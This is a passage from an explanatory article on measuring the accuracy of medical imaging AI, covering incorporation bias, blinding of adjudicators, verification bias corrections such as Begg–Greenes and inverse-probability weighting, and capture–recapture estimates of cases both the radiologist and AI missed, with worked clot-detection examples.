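In the independent-errors example, a perfect two-sided review gives both readers a measured sensitivity of 90.9%. Suppose instead that the adjudicators see the AI's marks and accept a fifth of its 1,782 disputed false flags. The new reference standard then contains 356 clots that don't exist, all of which count as detections for the AI and misses for the radiologist. The AI's measured sensitivity rises slightly to 91.2% and the radiologist's falls to 87.8%, even though the two are equally sensitive.

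The obvious remedy is blinding, or hiding the AI's result from the adjudicators. Removing the AI's marks from the image may not be enough. In a one-sided review, the adjudicators receive only scans that the AI flagged, so anyone who knows the design also knows the AI's result. Evaluators can prevent this by mixing in scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed.

Blinding is harder when the experts have to judge individual findings. Obuchowski gives the example of an AI that helps radiologists find liver lesions on CT. Evaluators combine the lesions the study's radiologists found without the AI with those the AI found. Three or more experts then independently decide which are real, and the majority decision becomes the reference standard. This introduces incorporation bias because the AI supplied some of the candidates. The experts can accept a lesion that only the AI found, but they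 aren't asked about any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

Leaving the AI's findings out of the pool would create the opposite problem, since any real lesion that only the AI found would count as a false positive. A better option is to keep both sets of findings and display them identically, so that the experts can't tell which came from the AI and favor either source. However, they still don't see lesions that both sources missed. Obuchowski's alternative is to have the experts read the unmarked images and use their majority decision. This takes more of their time but lets them find lesions outside the pool.

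### Training and testing on the same source of labels

An AI trained on radiologists' labels may learn their mistakes, and evaluators can't detect those mistakes if the same radiologists also label the test scans. If the radiologists call every faint gap in a small vessel a clot, the AI's flags on such gaps will count as correct. The effect is similar to incorporation bias, though not strictly an example of it, because the labelers never see the AI's output.

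In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) recommend that test images be completely independent of the data used to develop the AI. They consider images from other institutions more reliable than later images from the institution that supplied the development data, since the same people often return for screening and may appear in both sets. But new images don't ensure that the test labels are independent of the training labels. Labelers at another hospital may follow the same conventions, and a single public collection often supplies both sets of labels.

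Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) examined such a case in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 high-school students with no medical training to look for osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, on 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. The students did this once with an AI's help and once without, 28 days apart. The AI was trained on other labelled X-rays from the collection. The researchers chose the 50 test images so that the AI's answers matched the collection's labels on only 35, to see how students handled its mistakes.

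They then scored the students against the collection's labels and the grades of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees. The panel did not see the original labels, the AI's output or the students' answers. It graded the signs of disease as doubtful in 23 of the 50 X-rays, and the main analysis left these out.

| Students scored against | X-rays | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
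|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.40) |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |

An odds ratio above 1 means students did better with the AI. The improvement was statistically significant with the collection's labels but not with the panel's. The higher accuracy in the second row is weak evidence of the students' skill, because 21 of the remaining 27 X-rays showed disease, so always answering "disease" would have been right 77.8% of the time.

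The loss of significance is weak evidence of a real difference, because the two odds ratios are close and the confidence interval for the second includes the first. Baltay and colleagues found that most of the change came from dropping the 23 doubtful X-rays rather than relabeling the others. The collection's own labels gave an odds ratio of 1.14 on the 27 clear X-rays (also not significant) and 1.37 on the 23 doubtful ones.

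Two further analyses kept all 50 X-rays. The odds ratio was 1.02 when the doubtful ones all counted as healthy and 1.11 when they all counted as diseased, and neither was significant. The AI's apparent benefit therefore came largely from moving students toward the collection's answer on images the panel thought had no clear answer.

The panel's labels may not have been more accurate than the collection's original labels. Before the panel members discussed the images, their kappa was only 0.18 for the five grades of disease and 0.38 for disease versus no disease. They also gave higher grades on average than the original labelers, so they may just have had a lower threshold. The study shows that an AI's measured benefit can depend on how evaluators label borderline images, but it can't show which labels were right.

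The study also did not find that the AI had inherited the collection's mistakes. The AI agreed with the original label on 17 of the 28 X-rays (61%) where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 of the 22 (82%) where the panel agreed with it. Baltay and colleagues selected the images to include fixed numbers of false positives and false negatives, so this sample can't show whether such inheritance is common.

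### Recording a reading before the AI appears

The most direct way to keep the AI from influencing a radiologist's diagnosis is to record the diagnosis before the radiologist sees the AI's output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two ways to do this in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists. In a sequential design, each reader interprets a scan alone, records the result, and then looks again with the AI. In a cross-over design, readers interpret half of the scans alone and half with the AI, then swap the halves after a break long enough to forget the images.

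The sequential design is quicker, but readers who know they will see the AI's output may be less careful the first time. That would make the AI seem more useful than it is and make the first reading a worse reference standard. The FDA suggests randomly selecting some scans for which readers never see the AI's output, and telling readers which ones only after they have recorded their answers.

Baltay and colleagues used both designs. The students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and they also had a separate session without the AI. Their accuracy against the collection's labels was 60.4% in both cases, so there was no sign that they tried less hard when they expected help. Radiologists with a long list of scans to report might behave differently.

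A hospital could apply the same rule in daily work by requiring radiologists to make a preliminary diagnosis before the flag appears, but this would conflict with one of the main uses of a clot detector, moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. Evaluators can instead use reports from before the hospital installed the AI, or run the AI without showing its results, as Huang and colleagues did in the Taiwanese rib fracture study. All of these methods keep the AI from influencing the radiologist, but they don't correct the radiologist's own errors.

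### What the guidelines require

Reviewers of diagnostic test studies commonly use a tool called QUADAS to judge each study's risk of bias. The 2011 version, QUADAS-2, includes a question about whether the people who decided the reference diagnosis knew the result of the index test.

*Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined how reviewers of medical AI had applied QUADAS-2. In the reviews that used it, the reviewers had rated the reference standard as having a high or unclear risk of bias in 121 of 423 studies (28.6%). That seems low given that Kelly and colleagues found that two thirds of deep learning studies in radiology relied on the radiology report, although the two sets of studies are not the same.

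The current version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers begin by defining the ideal trial for their question. They then assess each accuracy estimate they select for risk of bias in four areas: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Separate assessments should help with imaging AI, since one study may score the AI against both the original reports and a blinded panel, and the two estimates should be rated differently. A version designed for AI, QUADAS-AI, was still in development according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, a 2026 review.

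*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an earlier checklist. Researchers who follow it should state who labeled the data, whether the labeling took place during normal care or afterward, and why they chose that reference standard. They should also report how they handled indeterminate results and whether the people who decided the reference diagnosis could see the index test's results.

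The checklist requires disclosure but not blinding, so a study whose adjudicators saw every AI mark could satisfy it by reporting that they did. Readers would at least know about the problem, which phrases such as "expert consensus" often hide.

The FDA's 2022 guidance comes closer to setting a rule about independence, although it is not legally binding. It recommends that developers explain how they established the reference diagnosis and resolved disagreements, how many clinicians took part, and what information those clinicians had. It also recommends that the clinicians who decide the reference diagnosis not be readers in the study that tests the AI. But its section on the reference standard does not mention hiding the AI's output from these clinicians, and its appendix does not include incorporation bias among the six sources of bias it explains.

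The guidance also excludes triage software, so it doesn't apply to clot detectors that developers market only for prioritizing urgent scans. The FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalizing it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

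## When only some patients receive the definitive test

Blinding prevents the AI's output from influencing the reference diagnosis, but it doesn't help when patients have no reference diagnosis. Doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, and a positive scan is one of their main reasons for ordering it. Statistical corrections work well under one assumption, but ordinary hospital data often violate it.

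### Partial and differential verification

In partial verification, some patients get the definitive test and the rest get no check, so evaluators leave them out of the two-by-two table. In differential verification, every patient gets a check, but the kind of check depends on the scan result. For example, patients with a positive scan might have an angiogram, while doctors follow the others to see whether they fall ill.

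The original PIOPED trial illustrates both. Its main report, *Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990), covers 931 patients, of whom 755 had an angiogram. The protocol required an angiogram after an abnormal scan. Of the 131 patients with a normal or near-normal scan, only 57 had one, according to Pavlou and colleagues (Kohn and colleagues give 55). The rest had only a year of follow-up.

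Excluding patients who had no angiogram leaves verification partial and gives a normal or near-normal scan a negative predictive value of 91%. Counting those patients as clot-free makes verification differential and raises the value to 96%. The investigators concluded that the true value lay in between, probably closer to 96%. The 91% figure is too low if doctors mostly chose the more worrying patients for an angiogram, and the 96% figure is too high if follow-up missed some clots.

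### How the two kinds distort accuracy

In the independent-errors example, suppose the hospital gives the definitive test to all 10,800 patients with an AI flag and to a random 5% of the 89,200 without one.

| | Clot | No clot | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 9,000 | 1,800 | 0 |
| AI negative | 50 | 4,410 | 84,740 |

Evaluators who use only the tested patients get a sensitivity of 99.4% (9,000 / 9,050) and a specificity of 71.0% (4,410 / 6,210), while the true figures are 90% and 98%. Sensitivity is too high because the tested group includes every clot the AI found but only one in twenty of those it missed. Specificity is too low because the group also includes every false alarm but only one in twenty of the correct negatives. The shared-errors example would give the same results, because the radiologist neither chooses which patients are tested nor decides the diagnosis.

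Under differential verification, the hospital would instead follow up the 89,200 AI-negative patients. If follow-up found 400 of the 1,000 missed clots, evaluators would count the other 600 patients as healthy. The AI's measured sensitivity would be 9,000 / 9,400, or 95.7%. Its measured specificity would also be slightly too high, but it would still round to 98.0% because there are so many healthy patients.

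This difference helps explain the results of two reviews, cited by Pavlou and colleagues, of how design flaws affect the diagnostic odds ratio. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In studies with differential verification, it was 1.6 times as high as in other studies in one review and 2.2 times as high in the other, although the first figure could be due to chance. In studies with partial verification, it was almost the same as in other studies (1.1 and 1.0 times as high).

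In the example, the odds ratio is 441 for both the true table and the partially verified one, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel exactly. Reviewers who looked only at odds ratios would therefore miss a 27-point error in specificity. With follow-up, the odds ratio is 1,110.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

The partially verified table still gives the correct predictive values. Of the tested patients, 83.3% of those with an AI flag have a clot, and 98.9% of those without a flag do not. These percentages match those for all 100,000 patients because the hospital tested every flagged patient and a random sample of the others. Begg and Greenes used Bayes' theorem to calculate sensitivity and specificity from these predictive values.

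Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of patients whom the AI called positive and negative, including those without a definitive test. Let q₊ and q₋ be the shares of tested patients in each group who have the disease. If the tested patients are typical of their group, the AI found about N₊q₊ diseased patients and missed about N₋q₋. Therefore

sensitivity = N₊q₊ / (N₊q₊ + N₋q₋)

specificity = N₋(1−q₋) / [N₋(1−q₋) + N₊(1−q₊)].

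In the example, q₋ is 50 / 4,460, or 1.12%, and multiplying it by 89,200 gives the 1,000 missed clots. The corrected sensitivity is 9,000 / 10,000, or 90%, and the corrected specificity is 88,200 / 90,000, or 98%.

The same formula gives a rough correction for PIOPED. The trial's published sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 10% when any abnormal scan counted as positive. About 87% of patients with abnormal scans had an angiogram, compared with 44% of those with normal or near-normal scans. If the tested patients in each group were typical of that group, the corrected sensitivity is about 96% and the specificity about 19%. The scan would still be poor at recognizing healthy patients, though its specificity would be nearly twice the published figure.

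### Inverse-probability weighting

Another way to make the correction is to let each tested patient represent similar untested patients. A patient who had a 5% chance of being tested counts as 1 / 0.05, or 20 patients. The 50 missed clots in the sample become 1,000, and the 4,410 healthy patients become 88,200. Patients with an AI flag were certain to be tested, so each counts once.

In general, if πᵢ is the probability that patient i gets the definitive test, then

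sensitivity = (sum of 1/πᵢ over tested patients with the disease and an AI flag) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all tested patients with the disease).

The formula for specificity uses the patients without the disease in the same way.

When the chance of testing depends only on the AI's result, weighting and the Begg–Greenes formula give identical answers. The answers can differ when evaluators also use information such as age and symptoms. The extended Begg–Greenes method then needs a model that predicts disease, while weighting needs one that predicts who gets tested. The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025; first published in a journal in 2022) also describes a "doubly robust" method that uses both models and still works if one of them is wrong.

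All these methods assume that the missing diagnoses are "missing at random", meaning that among patients with the same recorded information, those with and without the disease are equally likely to be tested. Despite the name, doctors may test flagged patients far more often than others. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of being tested. If a hospital tested no AI-negative patients, q₋ would be unknown and weighting could not recover it.

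### When doctors test the patients who look ill

In ordinary care, doctors decide whom to test, and they may notice things that no database records. Suppose all flagged patients in the same hospital still get the definitive test. Among the AI-negative patients, doctors test 300 of the 1,000 with a missed clot, because those 300 look ill, and 4,145 of the 88,200 healthy ones.

The number of tests is almost the same as before, but now 6.7% of the tested AI-negative patients have a clot. The Begg–Greenes formula applies that percentage to all 89,200 and estimates 6,020 missed clots, six times the true number. The corrected sensitivity is 9,000 / 15,020, or about 60%. Weighting gives the same answer. Without correction, the estimate would have been 9,000 / 9,300, or 96.8%, so the correction increases the error from 7 points to 30.

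The outcome depends on whether the hospital recorded what the doctors noticed. The same 300 and 4,145 tests could have arisen as follows:

| AI-negative patients | With a clot | Without a clot | Share tested | Clots found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 500 | 2,776 | 57% | 285 |
| Normal blood oxygen | 500 | 85,424 | 3% | 15 |

If the hospital recorded blood oxygen, evaluators could weight the 285 clots by 1 / 0.57 and the 15 clots by 1 / 0.03. They would then estimate 500 missed clots in each group, and the AI's sensitivity would again be 90%. If the doctors instead acted on how breathless a patient looked and nobody recorded it, the two-by-two table would be the same, but the evaluators would estimate a sensitivity of 60%.

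The corrected sensitivity will instead be too high if doctors avoid an invasive test in very frail patients and those patients have more clots than others.

### Sensitivity analysis and worst-case bounds

When doctors may have acted on unrecorded information, evaluators can repeat the calculation under different assumptions. This is called sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a test's sensitivity. Arifin and Yusof describe a version by Xiao-Hua Zhou that uses the ratio between a diseased patient's chance of receiving the definitive test and that of a healthy patient with the same result on the test being evaluated.

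In this example, only the ratio for AI-negative patients matters, because all the flagged patients were tested. Call it k. If doctors tested s diseased and r healthy patients among the N₋ whom the AI called negative, then

estimated number of missed clots = N₋·s / (s + k·r).

With k equal to 1, this is the Begg–Greenes correction. The true value in the example is 30% divided by 4.7%, or about 6.4.

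| Assumed k | Estimated missed clots | AI's estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11,279 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 6,020 | 59.9% |
| 2 | 3,115 | 74.3% |
| 4 | 1,585 | 85.0% |
| 6.4 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 641 | 93.4% |

The data fit every row equally well, so the evaluators have to choose k using other evidence, such as interviews with the doctors or a study at another hospital. If experts agreed only that k lay between 1 and 10, the evaluators could report a sensitivity of 60 to 93%. Specificity stays at about 98% throughout the table.

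Worst-case bounds make no assumption about how doctors chose whom to test. If the evaluators treat all 84,755 untested patients as healthy, the AI's sensitivity is 96.8% and its specificity is 98.0%, the highest possible values. If they treat them all as having a clot, sensitivity falls to 9.6% and specificity to 69.7%, the lowest possible values. The uncorrected sensitivity equals the upper bound and the uncorrected specificity equals the lower bound, as always happens when every flagged patient but only some of the others get the definitive test.

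The lower bound of 9.6% is implausible because it would require 94% of the scanned patients to have a clot. Outside knowledge of prevalence can therefore narrow the range. If no more than 12% of the patients could have a clot, the AI's sensitivity would be at least 75%. That limit would also cast doubt on the misleading correction, since a sensitivity of 60% implies that 15% of the patients had a clot.

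### The methods applied to 2,688 heart scans

Arifin and Yusof demonstrate several corrections on real data from a scan of blood flow in the heart muscle. The definitive test was coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Of 1,423 patients with a positive scan, 427 (30%) had an angiogram, and the angiograms found disease in 195. Of 1,265 with a negative scan, only 44 (3.5%) had an angiogram, and five of them had disease.

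| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Begg–Greenes, taking age into account | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Model in which disease itself affects who is tested | 71.2% | 64.4% |

Multiple imputation fills in each missing diagnosis with a plausible value, repeats this many times (85 here), and averages the results. It relies on the same missing-at-random assumption as the methods in the two rows above, so their close agreement is no evidence that the assumption is correct.

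The uncorrected sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of 95 to 100%, while the interval for the Begg–Greenes corrected sensitivity is 68 to 93%. The uncorrected estimate looks more precise only because it ignores the uncertainty about the 1,221 patients with a negative scan and no angiogram. The corrected estimate depends heavily on the five diseased patients among the 44. One more diseased patient would lower it to 79%, and one fewer would raise it to 85%.

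The last row drops the missing-at-random assumption but isn't necessarily the best estimate. It puts the positive predictive value at 65.5%, which implies that about 932 of the patients with a positive scan had heart disease. Doctors would then have sent 21% of those patients for an angiogram, compared with 47% of the patients with a positive scan but no heart disease. That would be surprising if doctors were trying to pick out the sickest patients. The counts alone can't determine how disease affected testing, so the 71.2% depends on the model's other assumptions.

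The worst-case bounds on sensitivity for these data run from 14% to almost 100%, because many patients with positive scans also had no angiogram. Still, the scan's specificity was far higher than 14% under all four corrections. Pavlou and colleagues cite another study of heart scans in which the Begg–Greenes correction changed the sensitivity from 98% to 65% and the specificity from 13% to 67%.

### Choosing in advance whom to test

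If evaluators randomly select which patients receive the definitive test, they don't have to guess how doctors chose them. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) set out a full plan for doing this in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. They study programs that search electronic health records for a disease or event, and their reference standard is a clinician's chart review. The problem has the same structure for an imaging AI that flags a small share of scans.

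Reviewers check every patient whom the program calls positive and a simple random sample of m patients from the N₋ it calls negative. If they find c diseased patients in the sample, the estimated number of missed cases is c × N₋ / m. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, and it is the weighting described above with a probability that the evaluators set themselves. With a true positives,

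sensitivity = a / (a + c·N₋/m).

Random selection also lets evaluators calculate the margin of error. In the independent-errors example, testing 4,460 of the AI-negative patients gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87 to 92% for sensitivity. The doctors in the earlier example ran almost as many tests, but because they chose which patients to test, sensitivity could be anywhere from 60 to 93%, even with an assumption about k. About 1,100 random tests would give a margin of about 5 points either way. Tang and colleagues recommend making this calculation before the review begins, using the program's predicted risks to guess how many cases it missed.

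The plan also has an optional second stage. After a small random pilot, reviewers can focus on groups where missed cases seem more common, such as patients whose predicted risk is just below the cutoff, but only if the pilot suggests a worthwhile gain in precision. The weights then account for the unequal chances of selection.

In simulations covering 162 scenarios, an uncorrected analysis of the reviewed patients overestimated sensitivity by an average of 12.9 percentage points and underestimated specificity by 38.1 points. Using the planned sample and its weights reduced the average error to about half a point for sensitivity and a negligible amount for specificity. Focusing on high-risk groups narrowed the confidence intervals by only about 4%, even when risk strongly predicted the missed cases.

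Tang and colleagues then tested the plan on a program that detects breast cancer recurrences. They had reviewed the charts of all 3,336 patients, so they could draw repeated samples and compare each estimate with the result of the full review.

| Recurrence within | Patients | Negative charts sampled | Sensitivity from full review | Average estimate | 95% range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
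| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 45 to 87% |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 49 to 94% |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 56 to 85% |

The averages are close to the truth, but a single study gets only one sample, so its estimate could be 20 points off. The program missed about 40 recurrences within three years, and a sample of 125 charts would contain about two of them. The two-stage version was no more accurate overall.

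The method fails if the review departs from the random plan. When Tang and colleagues made patients with the disease slightly more likely to be reviewed in the second stage (odds ratio 1.2), sensitivity estimates became too low and confidence intervals less reliable. In the example of doctors testing patients who looked ill, the odds ratio is almost 9.

Testing a random sample of the remaining patients can also correct a study in which doctors first chose whom to test. In that example, 84,755 AI-negative patients had no definitive test, and 700 of them had a clot. Testing a random 5% of them would find about 35 clots, and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of about 700. Adding the 300 clots that the doctors had already found gives about 1,000, which is the correct total.

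Catheter angiography for lung clots is too invasive to use on thousands of patients with negative scans just to evaluate software. Instead, evaluators can ask experts to re-read a random sample of scans, including some that both the radiologist and the AI called negative. But the formulas treat the experts' answers as correct, so any clot the experts also miss is still not counted.

### MRI for women chosen by an AI score

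The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial used an AI score to decide which women would get an MRI. MRI can find some breast tumors that mammography, the standard X-ray test, misses, but it takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The AI score combines a woman's long-term risk of breast cancer, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumor, and any signs of cancer in the image.

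Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. They used the AI to score the mammograms of 59,354 women. The 4,103 eligible women (6.9%) had a negative mammogram and a very high score. Of the 3,821 invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to MRI, and 559 had the scan. It led to a biopsy-confirmed cancer diagnosis in 36 women, or 64 per 1,000 scans.

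That is the yield of MRI among the women who were selected and took part. The Dutch DENSE trial, which selected women with extremely dense breast tissue, found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans. The large gap suggests that the AI score is a better way to choose women for MRI than breast density, although the trials took place in different populations.

We can't calculate mammography's sensitivity, the share of all women with breast cancer whom it detects, from this yield. Every woman in the MRI group had a negative mammogram, so mammography's sensitivity among these women alone would be 0 out of 36. The trial excluded women whose cancers mammography had found, because doctors had already called them back for further tests. It also gave no MRI to women with lower scores, so nobody knows how many cancers mammography missed among them.

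A rough calculation shows how much those women matter. Mammography in Sweden finds cancer in about 0.5% of women screened, or roughly 297 of 59,354. If MRI would have found 64 cancers per 1,000 in all 4,103 eligible women, mammography missed about 264 in that group. Its sensitivity would then depend on the rate among the other 55,251 women:

| Cancers that MRI would find per 1,000 women not selected | Implied sensitivity of mammography |
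|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 10 | 27% |

The rate is unlikely to be zero, because the Dutch trial found missed cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, and about 88% of such women scored too low to be selected. The first figure in the table may also be wrong, because only a third of the invited women took part and their risk may have differed from that of the rest.

The AI's sensitivity is unknown for the same reason. In a screened population of 8,101, Salim and colleagues estimate that 57 cancers would otherwise have appeared between screenings or at the next one, and that the 36 cancers correspond to 63% of these. But some tumors that MRI finds might not have appeared for several years, so the 36 may not all belong among the 57. MRI wasn't a definitive test for everyone either. The researchers treated 464 women with a normal or benign MRI as healthy without a biopsy, and 24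 women with suspicious findings had not had a biopsy when the results were published.

The trial's randomized comparison tests whether offering MRI to high-scoring women leads to earlier diagnosis. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that women who had the extra MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The trial's planned main outcome was cancer that appeared between screenings, had grown beyond 15 mm or had reached the lymph nodes. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the AI selects, but it provides no information about cancers missed in everyone else, because both groups had high scores.

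To estimate mammography's sensitivity, the researchers would also have needed to offer MRI to a random sample of women with lower scores. If mammography missed two cancers per 1,000 of these women, 5,000 MRI scans would find only about ten.

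## Estimating the disease that both the radiologist and the AI missed

Women outside the Swedish trial who had a negative mammogram and a low AI score had no MRI, so nobody knows how many of them had cancer. Most evaluations of imaging AI also lack a definitive test for patients whose scans both the radiologist and the AI read as negative. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this "extreme verification bias". If none of these patients has a definitive test, the data can't give the sensitivity of either the radiologist or the AI.

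Leaving out clots that both readers missed inflates both readers' measured sensitivities, as shown in the section on disagreements. If experts correctly diagnosed every scan that at least one reader called positive, the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 90.9% in the independent-errors example and 97.8% in the shared-errors example, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

Shared misses are hard to count because they are scattered among many more scans of healthy patients. They make up 100 of 87,418 double-negative scans (0.11%) in the independent-errors example and 800 of 88,800 (0.90%) in the shared-errors example.

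### Re-reading a random sample

The most direct approach is to draw double-negative scans at random and have experts read them again. If the experts make no mistakes, they should find about one clot per 1,000 scans in the independent-errors example and nine in the shared-errors example. Evaluators then scale up the result, so nine clots in 1,000 scans imply about 800 in all 88,800.

| Clots found in 1,000 scans | Estimated shared misses (95% confidence interval) | AI's estimated sensitivity |
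|---|---|---|
| 1, independent-errors example | 87 (2 to 486) | 90% (87 to 91%) |
| 9, shared-errors example | 799 (about 370 to 1,510) | 90% (84 to 94%) |

The sample may also contain no clots at all, which would happen about a third of the time in the independent-errors example. That doesn't prove that there are no shared misses. If a proportion r of double-negative scans contain a clot, the chance that n random scans are all clear is (1−r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

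r = 3/n.

By the rule of three, the rate of missed clots could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 clear scans. That would mean about 260 shared misses, so the AI's sensitivity would be at least 88.6%. A sample with no clots would also almost rule out the shared-errors example, in which the chance of 1,000 clear scans is less than 1 in 8,000.

The same sample is much less useful when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, with the same two readers and independent errors, there would be about 96,000 double-negative scans and only 10 shared misses. If a sample of 1,000 of those scans showed no clots, there could still be nearly 290 shared misses, more than a quarter of the number of clots already found, and the AI's sensitivity could be from 70 to 91%.

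More precision requires many more readings. In the shared-errors example, estimating the AI's sensitivity to within 2 percentage points would take about 5,500 scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* notes that the sample must include enough missed cases, and that the size needed may be hard to determine in advance. In its heart disease example, only 97 of 6,745 people with a negative test were in the verified group.

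### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A scan that scored just below the AI's threshold is more likely to contain a clot than one that scored near zero. Evaluators can therefore re-read a larger share of the scans just below the threshold to try to find more shared misses per reading. They can then weight the results, as described in the previous section, so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

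Suppose that a tenth of the double-negative scans in the shared-errors example have scores just below the threshold, and that this tenth contains 600 of the 800 shared misses. Experts have time for 1,000 readings.

| Scans read near the threshold | Scans read elsewhere | Clots the experts would expect to find | Margin of error on the estimate of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (simple random sample) | About 900 | 9 | ±520 |
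| 500 | 500 | 35 | ±400 |
| 900 | 100 | 61 | ±800 |

An even split finds almost four times as many clots as a simple random sample but narrows the margin of error by less than a quarter, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other 200 shared misses, which are spread over nearly 80,000 scans. The benefit was even smaller in the simulations by Tang and colleagues described earlier. Sampling even more heavily near the threshold makes the estimate worse. With only 100 scans from the larger group, about four samples in five would include none of its clots and put the total near 600, while a single clot would add 800 to the estimate.

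The AI's score is also least helpful for clots the AI did not detect at all. Evaluators could choose scans using other information, such as poor contrast, breathing motion, or hedged wording in the report. But they need to keep sampling scans that look unremarkable on every measure. Otherwise, they would have to assume those scans contain no clots.

### Errors by the experts who re-read

Experts can distort the estimate by reporting clots that aren't there. An expert with a specificity of 99%, the same as the radiologist in the imaginary hospital, would raise about 10 false alarms in 1,000 double-negative scans, which contain only one real clot in the independent-errors example. Scaling up all 11 findings to the full set of double-negative scans would give about 970 shared misses instead of 100 and lower the AI's estimated sensitivity to 83%. Evaluators should have further experts confirm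 each new finding, which adds little work because there are so few findings.

Overlooked clots cause the opposite error. If the experts found only half of the shared misses in the shared-errors example, they would estimate 400 shared misses and put the AI's sensitivity at 94%. They may also search less carefully if they know that two readers have already called every scan negative. Mixing in some scans with known clots would help keep the experts alert and show how many of those clots they find. However, the known clots are probably easier to see than the shared misses, because somebody has already found them.

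Some disease doesn't show on the image. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* examined 110 negative screening examinations of women who later received a breast cancer diagnosis. Five radiologists re-read the examinations without knowing the outcome, and none of the five marked anything suspicious on 53 of them. Some of those cancers may have started after the examination. Others may have been present but invisible, so re-reading the images would not have added them to the count.

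High overall agreement with experts isn't enough either. During the live evaluation described in *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, a random expert review of chest X-rays found good agreement between the experts and the reporting radiologists, with a kappa of 0.79. But this kappa combines all kinds of scan, so we can't tell from it how often the experts found disease on scans that both the radiologist and the AI had called negative.

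### Capture–recapture

When evaluators can't re-read any of the scans that both the radiologist and the AI called negative, they sometimes estimate how many cases both missed from the overlap in the cases they detected. The method comes from ecology, as *Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* explains. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the whole population.

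For lung clots, the radiologist makes the first catch and the AI the second. If the readers' errors are independent, the AI finds the same proportion of the clots that the radiologist found as of those the radiologist missed:

both / (both + radiologist only) = AI only / (AI only + shared misses).

Rearranging gives

shared misses = (AI only × radiologist only) / both.

In the independent-errors example, the estimate is 900 × 900 / 8,100, or 100. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of how completely two sources recorded cases in the Belgian region of Wallonia, gives the same formula. The researchers calculated their own total with a variant, Chapman's estimator, because they had few cases. Goldberg and Wittes (1978) applied capture–recapture to a breast cancer screening program in *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*. Böhning and Patilea (2008) adapted it to programs that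 verify only people with a positive test in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*.

The counts must include only confirmed disease. If the evaluators used every positive result, including false alarms, in the independent-errors example, the formula would give 2,682 × 1,782 / 8,118, or 589 shared misses.

The overlap should also include only cases where both readers found the same abnormality. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applies the method to hospital and drug-safety databases, lists true matches between sources as one of the method's conditions. On a scan, the AI may flag one spot while the radiologist reports another. If evaluators compare only the overall result for the scan, they count this as a clot that both readers found, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small.

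### When the two readers miss the same patients

Goldberg and Wittes require at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. An X-ray and a physical examination might be close to independent, but two readings of the same image usually aren't. In the shared-errors example, the formula gives 200 × 200 / 8,800, or about 5 shared misses, when there are really 800. The more closely the readers' errors coincide, the fewer clots only one of them finds, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many both missed.

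An odds ratio measures how far the errors depart from independence. In the shared-errors example, the AI finds 8,800 of the clots the radiologist found and misses 200, which is odds of 44 to 1. Of the clots the radiologist missed, it finds 200 and misses 800, which is odds of 1 to 4. The odds ratio is therefore 176. The true number of shared misses is always the capture–recapture estimate multiplied by this ratio, but calculating the ratio requires already knowing that number.

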